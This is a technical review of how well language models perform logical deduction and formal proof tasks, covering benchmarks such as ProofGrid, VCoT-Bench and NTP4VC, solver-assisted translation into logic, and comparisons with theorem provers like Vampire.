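GPT-5.4's score fell 37 points when its reasoning mode was turned off. With it on, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed accurate even when depth and width were both 20. Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 points between the easiest and hardest combinations of depth and width, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning lost 13.

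Many of the errors on "false" problems occurred because the model didn't finish the argument. One problem asks whether some animal builds nests, has no stripes and has webbed feet. The premises imply that an animal with webbed feet and no stripes cannot build nests, so the answer is "false". GPT-5.4 at high effort answered "unknown", because it found no proof that such an animal exists and didn't notice that the premises rule it out. It answered correctly when the same problem came with five distractors, so its success on a single problem may not be stable.

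Distractors lowered scores more than added length did. Qwen3-32B fell from 76.7% to 50.4% with 20 distractors, but only to 75.7% when Zheng and colleagues instead padded the original problems with about as many tokens of filler.

Some models also used facts that were not in the premises. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored 96.7% on university problems and 77.9% on mathematics problems, though the logical structures were identical. In one mathematics problem, the model was given that every natural number is a multiple of 2 and had to decide whether it follows that no natural number is a Mersenne number. The premises don't settle this, but the model used the fact that Mersenne numbers are odd and answered "true".

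Differences of a point or two between the top scores may not mean much, because two translation errors can cancel out and let a faulty problem through. The team inspected 50 problems and found no such case, but the fault rate could still be almost 6%.

Unlike the tests above, which grade a one-word answer, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) ask models for whole proofs in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them or fill in missing parts. Most of it uses propositional logic, in a notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt, and the rest uses plain equations. The symbols have no meaning outside the problem, so outside knowledge can't help or interfere. Problems and proofs are usually at most a few pages long. A program checks each proof, ignores minor notation errors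 and reports the first real error.

Models' scores differ much more here than on familiar tests. On the basic proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. The same models scored between 87.6% and 91.5% on MATH 500, a set of competition problems that require only final answers. On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, although o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition. These are 2025 models, so their scores are better evidence about the test than about what current models can do. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou published their 2026 report, which covers 24 models, some of the hardest tasks were still too difficult for any model.

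The checker also shows where the proofs fail. Models often had a good overall plan but made an invalid step while carrying it out. They could often identify the same step as invalid when it was presented alone, so a loop that checks each step separately might catch errors that a model makes while writing a long proof.

### Right answers from invalid steps

In *Beyond Correctness*, an earlier study with a different team, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) used the prover Vampire to check ordinary chains of thought. Ten models answered 1,083 problems from a variant of PrOntoQA, the similar but more varied ProofWriter, and FOLIO, which people wrote in more natural English. GPT-4o translated the premises, the conclusion and every reasoning step into first-order logic. Vampire then tested whether each step followed from the premises, and whether the valid steps together proved or refuted the conclusion.

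This test sorts correct answers into four groups. In the first, all the steps are valid and together they prove the answer. In the second, some steps are invalid, but the rest still prove the answer. In the third, all the steps are valid but they don't prove the answer. In the fourth, some steps are invalid and the rest don't prove the answer. GPT-3.5 gave an answer in one of the last two groups when asked whether Fiona is not big. It argued that Anne is big and answered "true", which happened to be correct.

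On the PrOntoQA variant, ordinary and reasoning models had similar accuracy but differed in the quality of their arguments. More than 96% of DeepSeek R1's responses had only valid steps and a complete proof, while Llama 3.1 8B often reached correct answers without a valid proof. Accuracy on short true-or-false problems can therefore overstate how well a model deduces. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the share of unsupported answers may be quite different now.

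The check itself makes errors. In one FOLIO problem, DeepSeek R1 wrote that a pet dog is a type of pet, which is trivially true. GPT-4o translated this as "every dog is a pet", which the premises did not imply, so the method marked the step as unsupported. On FOLIO the method failed to process about 32% of responses, compared with about 1% on the other two collections. It also passes steps that skip several inferences, because Vampire compares each step with the premises rather than with the lines just before it.

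Even so, the prover-based method assessed steps much more accurately than a language model alone. Zheng and colleagues compared each method's judgments of whether a step was true, false or undetermined with human labels. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines how many of a label's cases a method finds with how often it is right when it applies that label, and averaged it over the three labels. The prover-based method scored 94% on the PrOntoQA variant, 91% on ProofWriter and 84% on FOLIO. GPT-4o alone scored between 45% and 49%, and its errors were often rejections of correct steps that combined several premises.

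### One system translates and another deduces

If models make errors in deduction and solvers don't, it makes sense to have the model translate the problem and leave the deduction to a solver. Two systems from 2023 made this approach popular. Logic-LM had a language model write the problem in a formal language, passed it to a solver, and used the solver's error messages to revise the translation. LINC translated the premises and conclusion into first-order logic for a theorem prover and took a majority vote over several translations.

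The gains were large at the time. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) recount in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* that Logic-LM improved on GPT-4's chain of thought by 11.6 points on ProofWriter, and LINC improved on it by 26. Both figures include help from revision or voting, so it is hard to tell how much the solver itself contributed.

Wang and colleagues tested models without that help. A model either reasoned in words or wrote one translation of the problem, which a solver ran once. If the translation was malformed, the system guessed at random. The tests used 600 five-step ProofWriter problems, 500 five-step PrOntoQA problems, and 300 puzzles about putting objects in order.

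| Model | ProofWriter: words / solver | PrOntoQA: words / solver | Ordering puzzles: words / solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% / 98.7% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4% / 98.7% | 100% / 100% | 99.7% / 98.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 96.9% / 98.6% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.6% / 98.7% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.6% |

Using a solver now gives little of its earlier advantage on these collections, mainly because the models can now solve problems this short without one. To test longer problems, Wang and colleagues generated a set with up to 17 steps. They analyzed errors on this set using GPT-5's answers.

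| Steps needed | Chain of thought | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

In one of the deepest problems, the task is to determine whether a baker called Mason makes unfrosted cakes. The proof requires working backwards from the fact that Mason does not run a popular shop and ruling out one alternative after another. GPT-5 gave the wrong answer and no reasoning. A panel of four language models classified 76% of 169 GPT-5 errors as faulty inference, 18% as invented facts, and the rest as empty or incoherent text.

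The average combines very different results for the three possible answers. At 14 to 17 steps, chain of thought was right on 94% of the problems whose answer was "uncertain", but on only 43% of the true statements and 29% of the false ones. About 40% of these problems were uncertain, so answering "uncertain" every time would have scored about 40%. The errors resemble those on the monadic problems, in that a model that doesn't find the proof tends to conclude that there isn't one.

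The solver route shows the same pattern more weakly, with 58% on true statements and 56% on false ones. Z3 can easily handle a 17-step proof, so the errors come from the translation. If the model drops a premise or writes one idea as two different predicates, the conclusion no longer follows from the translated premises, and Z3 correctly reports this.

Wang and colleagues consider the solver's advantage an upper bound, because their generator starts from formal logic and its sentences are unusually easy to translate back. The depth at which the solver starts to help also depends on the model. GPT-5.4 at high effort averaged 97.4% on the monadic problems, which all have chains of 5 to 20 implications. This suggests that five steps is not a lasting limit, although the two sets of problems define depth differently and so aren't directly comparable.

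Adding a solver can make results much worse. GPT-5-nano scored 98.8% on ProofWriter when reasoning in words and 45% when using a solver. The smallest DeepSeek R1 variants kept writing attempted solutions in prose instead of translating the problem, so the solver could run almost none of their output. Gemma 3 27B scored 89.6% with a solver on PrOntoQA, whereas the smaller Gemma 3 12B got everything right in McGinness and Baumgartner's system. McGinness and Baumgartner used shorter problems and a format that required only facts, rules and a query, so the choice of formal language probably matters as much as the size of the model.

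Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, found a similar split with five models from 2024 and 2025, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Translating problems for the Z3 solver raised accuracy on ProofWriter by as much as 34.8%. On PrOntoQA and FOLIO, most of the models did better answering directly. None of the models had been trained to write for a solver, and such training could change these results.

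### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A malformed translation does little harm, because the solver rejects it. A well-formed translation with the wrong meaning is more dangerous. For example, take two premises and a question:

- Only members can enter.
- Ana is a member.
- Does it follow that Ana can enter?

If everyone who can enter is a member, or ∀x (enter(x) → member(x)), and Ana is a member, it doesn't follow that Ana can enter, because she might be barred for some other reason. Suppose the language model reverses the arrow when it translates the rule and writes ∀x (member(x) → enter(x)). Z3 receives this rule, the fact member(Ana) and the negated conclusion, not enter(Ana). It finds a contradiction and reports that the conclusion follows. Every step of the proof is valid and any proof checker would accept it, but the proof uses a rule that wasn't in the original problem.

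McGinness and Baumgartner's test would miss this error. With the reversed rule, Z3 gives different results for "Ana can enter" and its negation, which the test treats as a sign of a good translation. The test would flag the correct translation, because with that translation both queries are satisfiable. It works on PrOntoQA only because every question there has a definite answer.

In their study of written steps, Zheng and colleagues list mistakes that GPT-4o made on real test sentences. Three of these mistakes show how much the effects can vary.

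| Sentence | Error in the formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Alex is a gorpus, a sterpus, a numpus, or a gorpus | "And" in place of "or" | The solver can prove that Alex is all of these things |
| Everything displayed in the collection is either a plant or an animal | Allows something to be both | The solver can't conclude that a displayed plant is not an animal |
| Show Your Love is a song recorded by the South Korean boy band BtoB 4u | Omits that BtoB 4u is a boy band | Conclusions about boy bands become unprovable |

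To measure how often this happens, Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, had three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini) translate sentences one at a time. Between 66% and 74% of the translations matched the reference formula on PrOntoQA, ProofWriter and a similar collection called RuleTaker. On longer sentences with 7 to 10 predicates, only 23% matched, and 43% were not well-formed. These models are far weaker than the leading ones, but even rare errors matter when a problem has many sentences. If errors were independent, a model with 99% accuracy per sentence would translate only about 83% of 18-sentence problems correctly.

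Asking a language model to check a translation from English into logic works poorly on long sentences. In a test on 2,000 long sentences, half of them paired with a formula containing one deliberate error, Qwen2.5-7B accepted nearly all the correct formulas but also half of the wrong ones. Translating the formula back into English and then into logic again was no better overall as a check, partly because the return translation can repeat or hide the original mistake.

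Clark and Katz use a hand-built grammar of English instead. A parser derives the possible meanings of a sentence, fixed rules turn each one into a formula, and Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. For the club sentence, Z3 would find a counterexample in which a member can't enter, so the method would reject the translation. If the parser can't parse the sentence or the search is incomplete, the method gives no result. On the 2,000 long sentences, it made no errors and always gave a result.

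The method needs several possible meanings for each sentence because ordinary sentences are often ambiguous. "Every student read a book" may mean that each student read some book, or that there is one book they all read. These are different formulas, and the second implies the first but not the reverse. A test that accepts only one reference formula would mark a legitimate reading as wrong. The method also made the opposite mistake, accepting "no A is P" as a reading of "some A is not P" because the grammar allows it, though few speakers would intend it.

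This caution limits how many questions can be answered. Clark and Katz let a symbolic reasoner answer a question only if every premise and the question itself had passed. All its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5% of ProofWriter questions, 56.7% of PrOntoQA questions and 70.2% of RuleTaker questions. They also had to prepare a separate set of interpretation rules for each collection. These collections use simple, regular English, so a contract or a requirements document would be much harder to interpret.

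### How much carries over to program verification

The premises of all these problems already contain everything the proof needs, so the tests cover the routine steps of a proof but not tasks like finding the invariant i ≤ n. A model's score is therefore weak evidence of whether it can write useful proof hints. Even a model with a low score might write them, because verification tools leave the routine steps to a solver.

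The generated problems also use simpler logic than program verification does. They have no arrays or memory and almost no arithmetic, and Z3 solves the PrOntoQA ones in milliseconds. Real verification conditions can combine quantifiers with arithmetic, and the solver may fail to reach an answer on those.

Some of the weaknesses probably carry over to formal verification. A large codebase contains many definitions and lemmas that are irrelevant to the current goal, much like distractors. A model that uses its knowledge of Mersenne numbers might also assume that a function named "sort" returns a sorted list, even if the specification guarantees only a list of the same length. A prover would reject a proof that depended on this assumption.

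Mistranslation is a smaller problem for the code than for the requirements. The verification tool itself turns the annotated program into logic, but a reversed condition in the specification can let a prover certify the wrong program.

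## Can models restore the steps of a solver's proof? The VCoT-Bench study

Routine deduction is harder to test on real programs than on generated puzzles, because the solver's steps are normally hidden. Verus, for instance, reports only whether a Rust program passed and, if not, which condition failed. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, Xie and Wang (2026) recovered the hidden steps for 150 verified Rust programs, deleted some of those steps, and asked ten language models to restore them. The models did badly, and Xie and Wang conclude that they fall well short of automated theorem provers. However, several features of the study's design make it hard to tell why the scores were low.

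### From Z3's proof to readable steps

Z3 can record how it reached a contradiction as a list of small inferences, each labeled with one of 36 rules. For the exit condition of the index loop, a shortened record might look like this:

1. i ≤ n (asserted: the invariant)
2. not i < n (asserted: the loop has ended)
3. i ≥ n (rewriting of line 2)
4. i ≠ n (asserted: the negated goal)
5. not i ≤ n, or not i ≥ n, or i = n (theory lemma, true of all integers)
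6. contradiction (resolution on lines 1, 3, 4 and 5)

Line 5 contains the arithmetic the proof depends on, while line 3 only restates line 2. Xie and Wang rank the 36 rules by importance, with theory lemmas near the top and rules such as "t = t" or swapping the two sides of an equation near the bottom.

Most of a real solver proof is low-level bookkeeping. The paper's running example is a function that replaces the last element of one list with all the elements of another, so that [1, 2, 3] and [7, 8] give [1, 2, 7, 8]. One loop copies the first list without its last element, and another appends the second list. Z3's proof of this short program has 10,003 lines, and 81.69% of them are low-level.

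Xie and Wang built a pipeline called VCoT-Lift to turn such a proof into something a person can read. It has four main stages:

- A transformer (here a program stage, not the neural network design) rewrites the solver's steps as Verus assertions, lemmas and invariants.
- A checker reviews the rewritten steps.
- A pruner deletes steps that are trivial or repeat their neighbours, and has to justify each deletion. In the list program it removes an assertion that the index lies between 0 and the length of the second list, because the loop invariant already contains this.
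- A repair stage runs Verus on the result and passes the error messages to a language model, which revises the proof until Verus accepts it.

Xie and Wang call the finished text a verification chain of thought, or VCoT. For the list program, it begins with lemmas about cutting and joining lists. It then gives the first loop's invariant, which is that the output so far equals the opening stretch of the first list. After that loop, a bridging step adds an empty piece of the second list to put the result into the form the second loop's invariant needs. The second invariant is that the output equals the shortened first list followed by the opening stretch of the second. The last step uses the lemma that a stretch running the full length of a list is the whole list.

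Lifting makes the proof text 6.5 times longer on average. It adds about 15 assertions and two lemmas per program, but the number of loop invariants grows by only 1.99%. Z3's proofs contain few new invariants because people had already supplied them, and Z3 only had to confirm that each loop iteration preserves them.

Verus's check guarantees that the lifted steps are valid, but not that they match Z3's original proof, since Verus accepts any true assertion that Z3 can prove, including one that a language model invented during the rewriting.

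### The tasks and the scoring formula

The 150 programs come from Verus-Bench, a public collection of small verified programs, many of them textbook exercises on arrays and lists. Xie and Wang divide each lifted proof into blocks. A block is one lemma, all the invariants of one loop, or all the assertions between two lines of executable code. VCoT-Bench consists of 1,988 tasks in which some blocks are missing:

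| What varies | How blocks are removed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | One random block, then two, and so on up to all of them | 1,159 |
| Type | All invariants, all assertions or all lemmas | 439 |
| Position | Blocks in the first, middle or last third of the proof | 390 |

The models received no worked examples and could not run Verus. Two tests then graded each answer. Verus, with verification turned off, determined whether the answer was well-formed. A language model judged whether it had the same meaning as the deleted text. The overall score is

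(N₃ + 0.5 × N₂ + 0.25 × N₁) / N,

where N₃ counts answers that pass both tests, N₂ those with the right meaning but faulty syntax, N₁ those with good syntax but the wrong meaning, and N all answers. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 30 are fully right, 10 are right but malformed, 40 are well-formed but wrong, and 20 are wrong on both counts. The score is 30 + 5 + 10, or 45%, although a verifier could use only 30 of the answers.

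### Scores for ten models

With 10% of the blocks missing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest accuracy, at 71.58%, and gpt-oss 20B the lowest, at 32.89%. With every block missing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 17.22% and the thinking mode of Qwen 3 8B to 0.66%. All the models lost most of their accuracy by the time 40% of the blocks were missing, and declined more slowly after that.

The 17.22% score is lower than the 25% a model would get for well-formed statements that were all wrong, so part of the drop must come from failing to write valid Verus code. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were well-formed 91.58% of the time when 10% of the blocks were missing, and 45.7% of the time when all of them were missing.

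The other two groups of tasks show which steps were hardest to restore. Qwen 3 appears twice because Xie and Wang ran it with and without its thinking mode.

| Model | Invariants | Assertions | Lemmas | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.7% | 39.6% | 51.5% | 69.0% | 46.4% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.4% | 34.3% | 55.5% | 58.3% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
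| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.1% | 23.0% | 42.8% | 62.7% | 36.2% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.7% | 28.6% | 41.6% | 67.1% | 47.7% | 62.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.6% | 27.2% | 42.6% | 58.9% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 49.5% | 29.5% | 44.4% | 56.7% | 32.3% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.6% | 28.9% | 38.5% | 53.5% | 27.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% | 32.9% | 36.3% | 49.0% | 36.9% | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 17.7% | 21.6% | 26.2% | 19.8% | 9.8% | 28.7% |
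| Qwen 3 8B, thinking off | 26.9% | 13.7% | 23.6% | 33.5% | 16.5% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B, thinking on | 10.0% | 11.5% | 22.4% | 22.9% | 14.8% | 35.6% |

A later version of the paper attributes Gemini 3 Pro's scores to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the original list of models names a Gemini 3 Pro checkpoint. Every model with a date in that list is from 2025, and no one seems to have published a rerun with newer models.

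Xie and Wang argue that models score low on assertions because an assertion has to be exactly right about the program's state at one point, whereas a model can get further on familiar patterns when it writes an invariant or a lemma. They argue that the middle of a proof is harder to restore because it has to connect the constraints set up at the start to the recognizable closing patterns at the end.

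### Meaning and syntax separately

The separate results for syntax and meaning support only one of those explanations. These are averages over the eleven rows above:

| Missing steps | Well-formed | Right meaning | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariants | 66% | 39% | 43% |
| Assertions | 20% | 39% | 26% |
| Lemmas | 58% | 37% | 39% |
| First third | 67% | 49% | 50% |
| Middle third | 37% | 37% | 31% |
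| Last third | 62% | 54% | 52% |

Models score worse overall on assertions than on invariants because they wrote the assertions in faulty Verus syntax. According to the paper, assertions often need explicit conversions to Verus's unbounded integer type, which the models frequently left out. When only meaning is judged, assertions are on average no harder than invariants, but this varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse on the meaning of assertions than of invariants, while GPT-5 mini did much better.

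The middle of the proof remains the hardest part on both measures, and every model had its lowest score for meaning there. But Xie and Wang note that blocks in the middle tend to contain longer expressions with nested function calls, while blocks at either end often state simple bounds or equalities. The scores therefore don't show whether position itself makes a block harder to restore.

The formula also lets a model earn a respectable score with almost no answers that a verifier could use. We can calculate the percentage of answers that passed both tests from the three published percentages by taking four times the overall score and subtracting twice the meaning score and the syntax score. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 29.5% overall on assertions, but only 1.4% of its answers, or two of 146, passed both tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed both on about 25% of the assertion tasks and 59% of the invariant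 tasks.

Faulty syntax matters more for a model that gets a single attempt than for a proof agent, which can run Verus, see that a conversion is missing and add it. Xie and Wang's own pipeline relies on such a loop because its language models often made errors of syntax and meaning when writing Verus. The pipeline's repair stage also received grammar rules, example repairs and expert advice about misleading error messages. The tested models had none of this help, so the benchmark compares their first drafts with a reference text that other language models had been able to correct.

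Repeated attempts without feedback helped only a little. When Xie and Wang took the best of ten attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 39.6% to 46.9% on assertions, and GPT-5.2 from 34.3% to 45.0%. If each of Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at an assertion task had an independent 25% chance of being fully correct, at least one of ten would be correct about 94% of the time. The small gain means the model mostly failed the same tasks each time.

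### Did "thinking" make the models worse?

Qwen 3 usually scored higher with its thinking mode off, and Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro on most position tasks. Xie and Wang suggest that long reasoning may add noise to formal proofs, leading models to invent predicates or depart from the intended meaning.

The Gemini comparison is weak evidence for this, because Flash is a separate, faster model, not Gemini 3 Pro with its reasoning turned off. The settings are a bigger problem. An early version of the paper reports default settings, while a later one says the main results used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token. Greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of 0, where temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens.

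Several of these models aren't meant to run that way. Qwen's documentation tells users not to use greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can degrade performance and cause endless repetition. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 for all Gemini 3 models and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results, particularly on complex reasoning tasks.

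GPT-5.2 probably did no extended reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* states that the model's default reasoning effort is "none" and that it accepts a temperature setting only at that level, so both descriptions of the experiment suggest that it answered without reasoning tokens. The closely related GPT-5.4 did much worse on monadic logic problems without its reasoning mode, so GPT-5.2 might have scored far higher on VCoT-Bench with reasoning turned on. According to the same guide, GPT-5 mini rejects any request that sets a temperature, so the researchers can't have used "greedy decoding" for all ten models unless they found another way to impose it.

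The best-of-ten runs are a partial check, because they needed some randomness. In those runs, Qwen 3's two modes were almost level on lemmas (25.0% with thinking, 25.1% without) and on the last third of the proof. On invariants, the thinking mode still trailed by 12.1% to 28.9%. Some of Qwen's deficit may therefore be real, but the model has only 8 billion parameters and made most of its extra errors in syntax, so the deficit is weak evidence about whether extended reasoning harms the leading models.

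### A steep fall without any loss of skill

Xie and Wang interpret the drop from 71.58% to 17.22% as a sign that models rely on local pattern matching and can't build long deductive chains without the surrounding text. They attribute the steep early part of the curve to the loss of "structural anchors", which models need to infer the logic of the proof.

Simple arithmetic can produce much the same curve. Each task receives one grade, however many blocks are missing. Suppose an answer counts as right only if every block is right, and a model restores each block with a constant probability of 0.72. The chance of restoring all k blocks is then 0.72^k.

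| Missing blocks, out of eight | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 6 | 14% |
| 8 | 7% |

Eight blocks is typical for a program. The first group has one task for every possible number of missing blocks, and its 1,159 tasks come from 150 programs, so the average is 7.7 blocks per program.

The imaginary model loses 35 points between one missing block and three, and only 30 more between three and eight. Its curve is steep at first and flatter later, as in the study, even though it has no threshold and the model's skill is the same throughout. The real scores include partial credit, so 0.72 is a rough stand-in for success on one block. The share of GPT-5.2's answers with the right meaning is a cleaner measure, and it fell from 73.68% with 10% of the blocks missing to 27.15% with all of them missing. If GPT-5.2 had a constant, independent 73.68%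 chance of restoring each block, it would restore all of an eight-block program about 9% of the time, so it did better than this assumption predicts.

Some of that difference comes from the mix of programs. A program with a single block can appear only in the group where 100% is missing, and Xie and Wang acknowledge that such small programs inflate the scores there. Errors probably also cluster in difficult programs, which would raise the score.

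None of this shows that the models' skill is constant. A missing invariant may well make the neighbouring assertions harder to restore, but a single grade per task can't separate that effect from the ordinary accumulation of errors. Grading each block on its own, and comparing the same block with more or less of its surroundings removed, would separate the two.

### The judge and the reference answer

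GPT-5 mini judged the meaning of the models' answers. To test it, Xie and Wang labeled the answers to 100 tasks themselves. Its verdicts matched theirs 92.7% of the time on average, the highest of eight candidate judges. Agreement ranged from 86% on GPT-5 mini's own answers to 99% on those of Qwen 3 with thinking turned off. The judge wrongly accepted 6.7% of the incorrect answers from OpenAI's models and 7.5% of those from other developers' models.

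GPT-5 mini was also one of the ten models tested, and it got the highest score for the meaning of assertions, ahead of GPT-5.2. The false-acceptance rates show no sign of favouritism. An error rate of this size could reorder models with similar scores, but it couldn't explain GPT-5.2's fall from 73.68% to 27.15%.

Language-model judges can do much worse in this field. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a benchmark for writing Verus specifications, a language-model judge missed 26% of the failures that the benchmark's own evaluator caught. That figure doesn't apply to VCoT-Bench, which uses a different task and judge, but it shows why the VCoT-Bench judge needed to be checked against human labels.

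The human labels are also limited, because the authors, like the judge, decided whether an answer was equivalent to the deleted text, not whether it would complete the proof. In the index loop, the invariants i ≤ n and 0 ≤ i ≤ n are not equivalent, because the second also rules out negative values, yet Dafny can verify the program with either one. A strict judge given i ≤ n as its reference could mark the other invariant wrong. High agreement between the judge and the authors doesn't show how often this happens, because both applied the same standard.

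The problem grows with the number of missing blocks. There are few sensible ways to fill in a single missing assertion, given the surrounding proof. But a model that has to restore everything can organize the proof differently, use other lemmas, or write a much shorter version that Verus would accept. The reference is one long version among many, so some of the fall in the scores may come from valid proofs that differ from it.

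Xie and Wang wanted to know whether models can restore the steps of a proof, so they needed some comparison with a reference. Checking only whether Verus accepts the program would not have been enough. The original programs already passed with their original hints, and most of the assertions in the lifted proofs are extra. If a task deletes only extra assertions, Verus will usually accept the program with the gap left blank, so a model could pass by writing nothing.

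*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty with a different task, in which a model has to produce code, a formal specification and a machine-checkable proof for competitive-programming problems. A verifier can accept any valid proof, whether or not it resembles a reference.

### What Z3 was given, and what a hint writer needs

Z3 has no score on VCoT-Bench, so the conclusion that models fall short of theorem provers doesn't come from a direct comparison. Z3 produced its proofs from programs that already contained human-written invariants and other hints, while in the hardest tasks, the models had to write everything. Z3 would also struggle without those hints, as Why3's provers did when Xu and colleagues removed only some of them.

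Nearly all the missing invariants come from the original programs, where people wrote them as hints that Z3 needed. Most of the missing assertions come from lifting, so they describe work that Z3 did unaided. A low score on assertions therefore gives little reason to doubt that a model can write useful hints, though it is relevant to whether the model could replace the solver.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both Gemini models did better on invariants than on the other two types, which is encouraging for hint writing. But these tasks were easier than finding an invariant from scratch, because the lifted assertions and lemmas stayed in place and can reveal much of the answer. In the list program, the bridging step before the second loop is almost the same as that loop's invariant with the index set to 0. Verus-Bench has also been public since 2024, so the original invariants may have been in the models'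 training data.

The paper's abstract became more cautious between versions. In the first, the question was whether models "truly understand" the deductions that verification requires. In the version listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, the question is whether they can "systematically reconstruct" the steps, which is closer to what the tasks measure. Both versions include the comparison with automated theorem provers, although no prover, or model with access to one, attempted the tasks.

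## Provers and language models on the same proof goals

VCoT-Bench compared language models with a record of Z3's work, not with Z3 itself. A fairer comparison gives provers and models the same goals and uses a proof checker to test their attempts. Hammers make this possible in Isabelle and Rocq, because a hammer and a model must both produce a proof that the same kernel accepts.

### How strong provers are in 2026

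The annual world championship for provers, the CADE ATP System Competition (CASC), took place in Lisbon on 27 July 2026. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, lists 23 systems in four divisions:

- first-order theorems
- higher-order theorems, in which "for all" can also range over functions and properties
- theorems that consist only of equations
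- first-order statements that do not follow from their axioms, for which a system has to show that no proof exists

The rules make it hard to win by memorizing answers. The problems come from a new release of the TPTP library (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), which the organizers publish only after the competition has started. They also remove comments, shuffle the formulas and reverse equations at random. Each system runs without human help on one eight-core processor. The minimum time limit is two minutes per problem, and the limit for a first-order problem in a run log from TPTP (2026) is three minutes. A system gets credit only if it outputs an acceptable proof or counterexample.

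Provers must be sound, but they don't have to be complete. Before the competition, the organizers test the provers in the three theorem divisions on non-theorems. If a system "proves" one, its developers must repair or withdraw the system.

TU Wien Informatics, Vampire's home institution, reports in *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) that Vampire won every division for the second year running. The prover's 2026 version can use a neural network to choose the next clause. No large language model competed, though a Montpellier team wrote its prover, VIP, with extensive help from one.

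According to TPTP, Vampire 5.0 won the 2025 competition for higher-order problems without equality by solving 87 of 100, while E solved 68 and Leo-III solved 52. The organizers choose problems that distinguish between the systems, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a prover succeeds on a whole class of problems.

The Equational Theories Project provides a complete class of problems. The mathematician Terence Tao proposed it in 2024 to determine which simple laws about one operation, written ∗, imply which others. Commutativity, x ∗ y = y ∗ x, doesn't imply associativity. For example, taking the average of two numbers is commutative, but (0 ∗ 0) ∗ 4 is 2 and 0 ∗ (0 ∗ 4) is 1. The law x ∗ y = u ∗ w does imply commutativity, because it makes all products equal. The project covers 4,694 laws, which form 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws.

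Janota (2025), in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, ran Vampire on every pair without using one answer to settle another. He alternated between deriving clauses until reaching the empty clause and searching for a finite table of values for ∗ that obeys the first law and breaks the second. Two quick passes settled 99.9% of the pairs, and runs of up to ten minutes settled most of the rest.

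Vampire proved 8,173,585 implications, refuted 13,854,295 and left 1,062 undecided. The project had already shown that all the undecided ones are false, so Vampire proved every true implication in the collection. Only 310 of the undecided pairs need an infinite counterexample, so Vampire also failed to find finite counterexamples for several hundred pairs.

First-order provability is semidecidable, so it isn't surprising that only false statements were left unproved. But semidecidability gives no reason to expect that ten minutes would be enough to prove every true one. These statements are short and concern a single operation, though, and the conditions generated from real programs are much longer.

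### 600 verification conditions in three languages

The benchmark NTP4VC (Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions) tests provers and language models on conditions generated from programs. To build it, Xu and colleagues took verified programs, erased the hints described earlier, and generated the conditions again. Half of the 600 conditions, called "Pearls of Programs", come from short but difficult Why3 programs, such as sorting, balanced trees and entries from verification contests. The other half come from real C code, including the Linux kernel's scheduler, the linked-list library of the Contiki operating system and the maths library of a drone autopilot. An average condition has 583 atomic terms and about 11 quantifiers.

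The team translated each condition into Lean, Isabelle and Rocq with about 800 expert-written rules per language. They couldn't find enough suitable conditions already written in Lean, because few industrial verification projects use it. Fixed rules also avoided the translation errors that a language model would have introduced.

The models received the condition, the relevant definitions and earlier lemmas, but no worked examples or error messages. They had up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, and the proof assistant had ten minutes to check each proof. Where the table shows two figures separated by a slash, the first is the share of conditions proved in one attempt and the second is the share proved in at least one of eight attempts.

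| System | Lean | Rocq | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer, one run | – | – | 18.00% |
| CoqHammer, one run | – | 5.67% | – |
| Minilang's model, which can call Sledgehammer | – | – | 2.08% / 11.46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.50% / 1.67% | 0.50% / 3.17% | 1.34% / 6.25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67% / 1.00% | 0.83% / 3.33% | 1.19% / 3.13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.33% / 1.17% | 0.33% / 1.67% | 0.74% / 3.42% |
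| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 1.67% / 3.00% | – | – |
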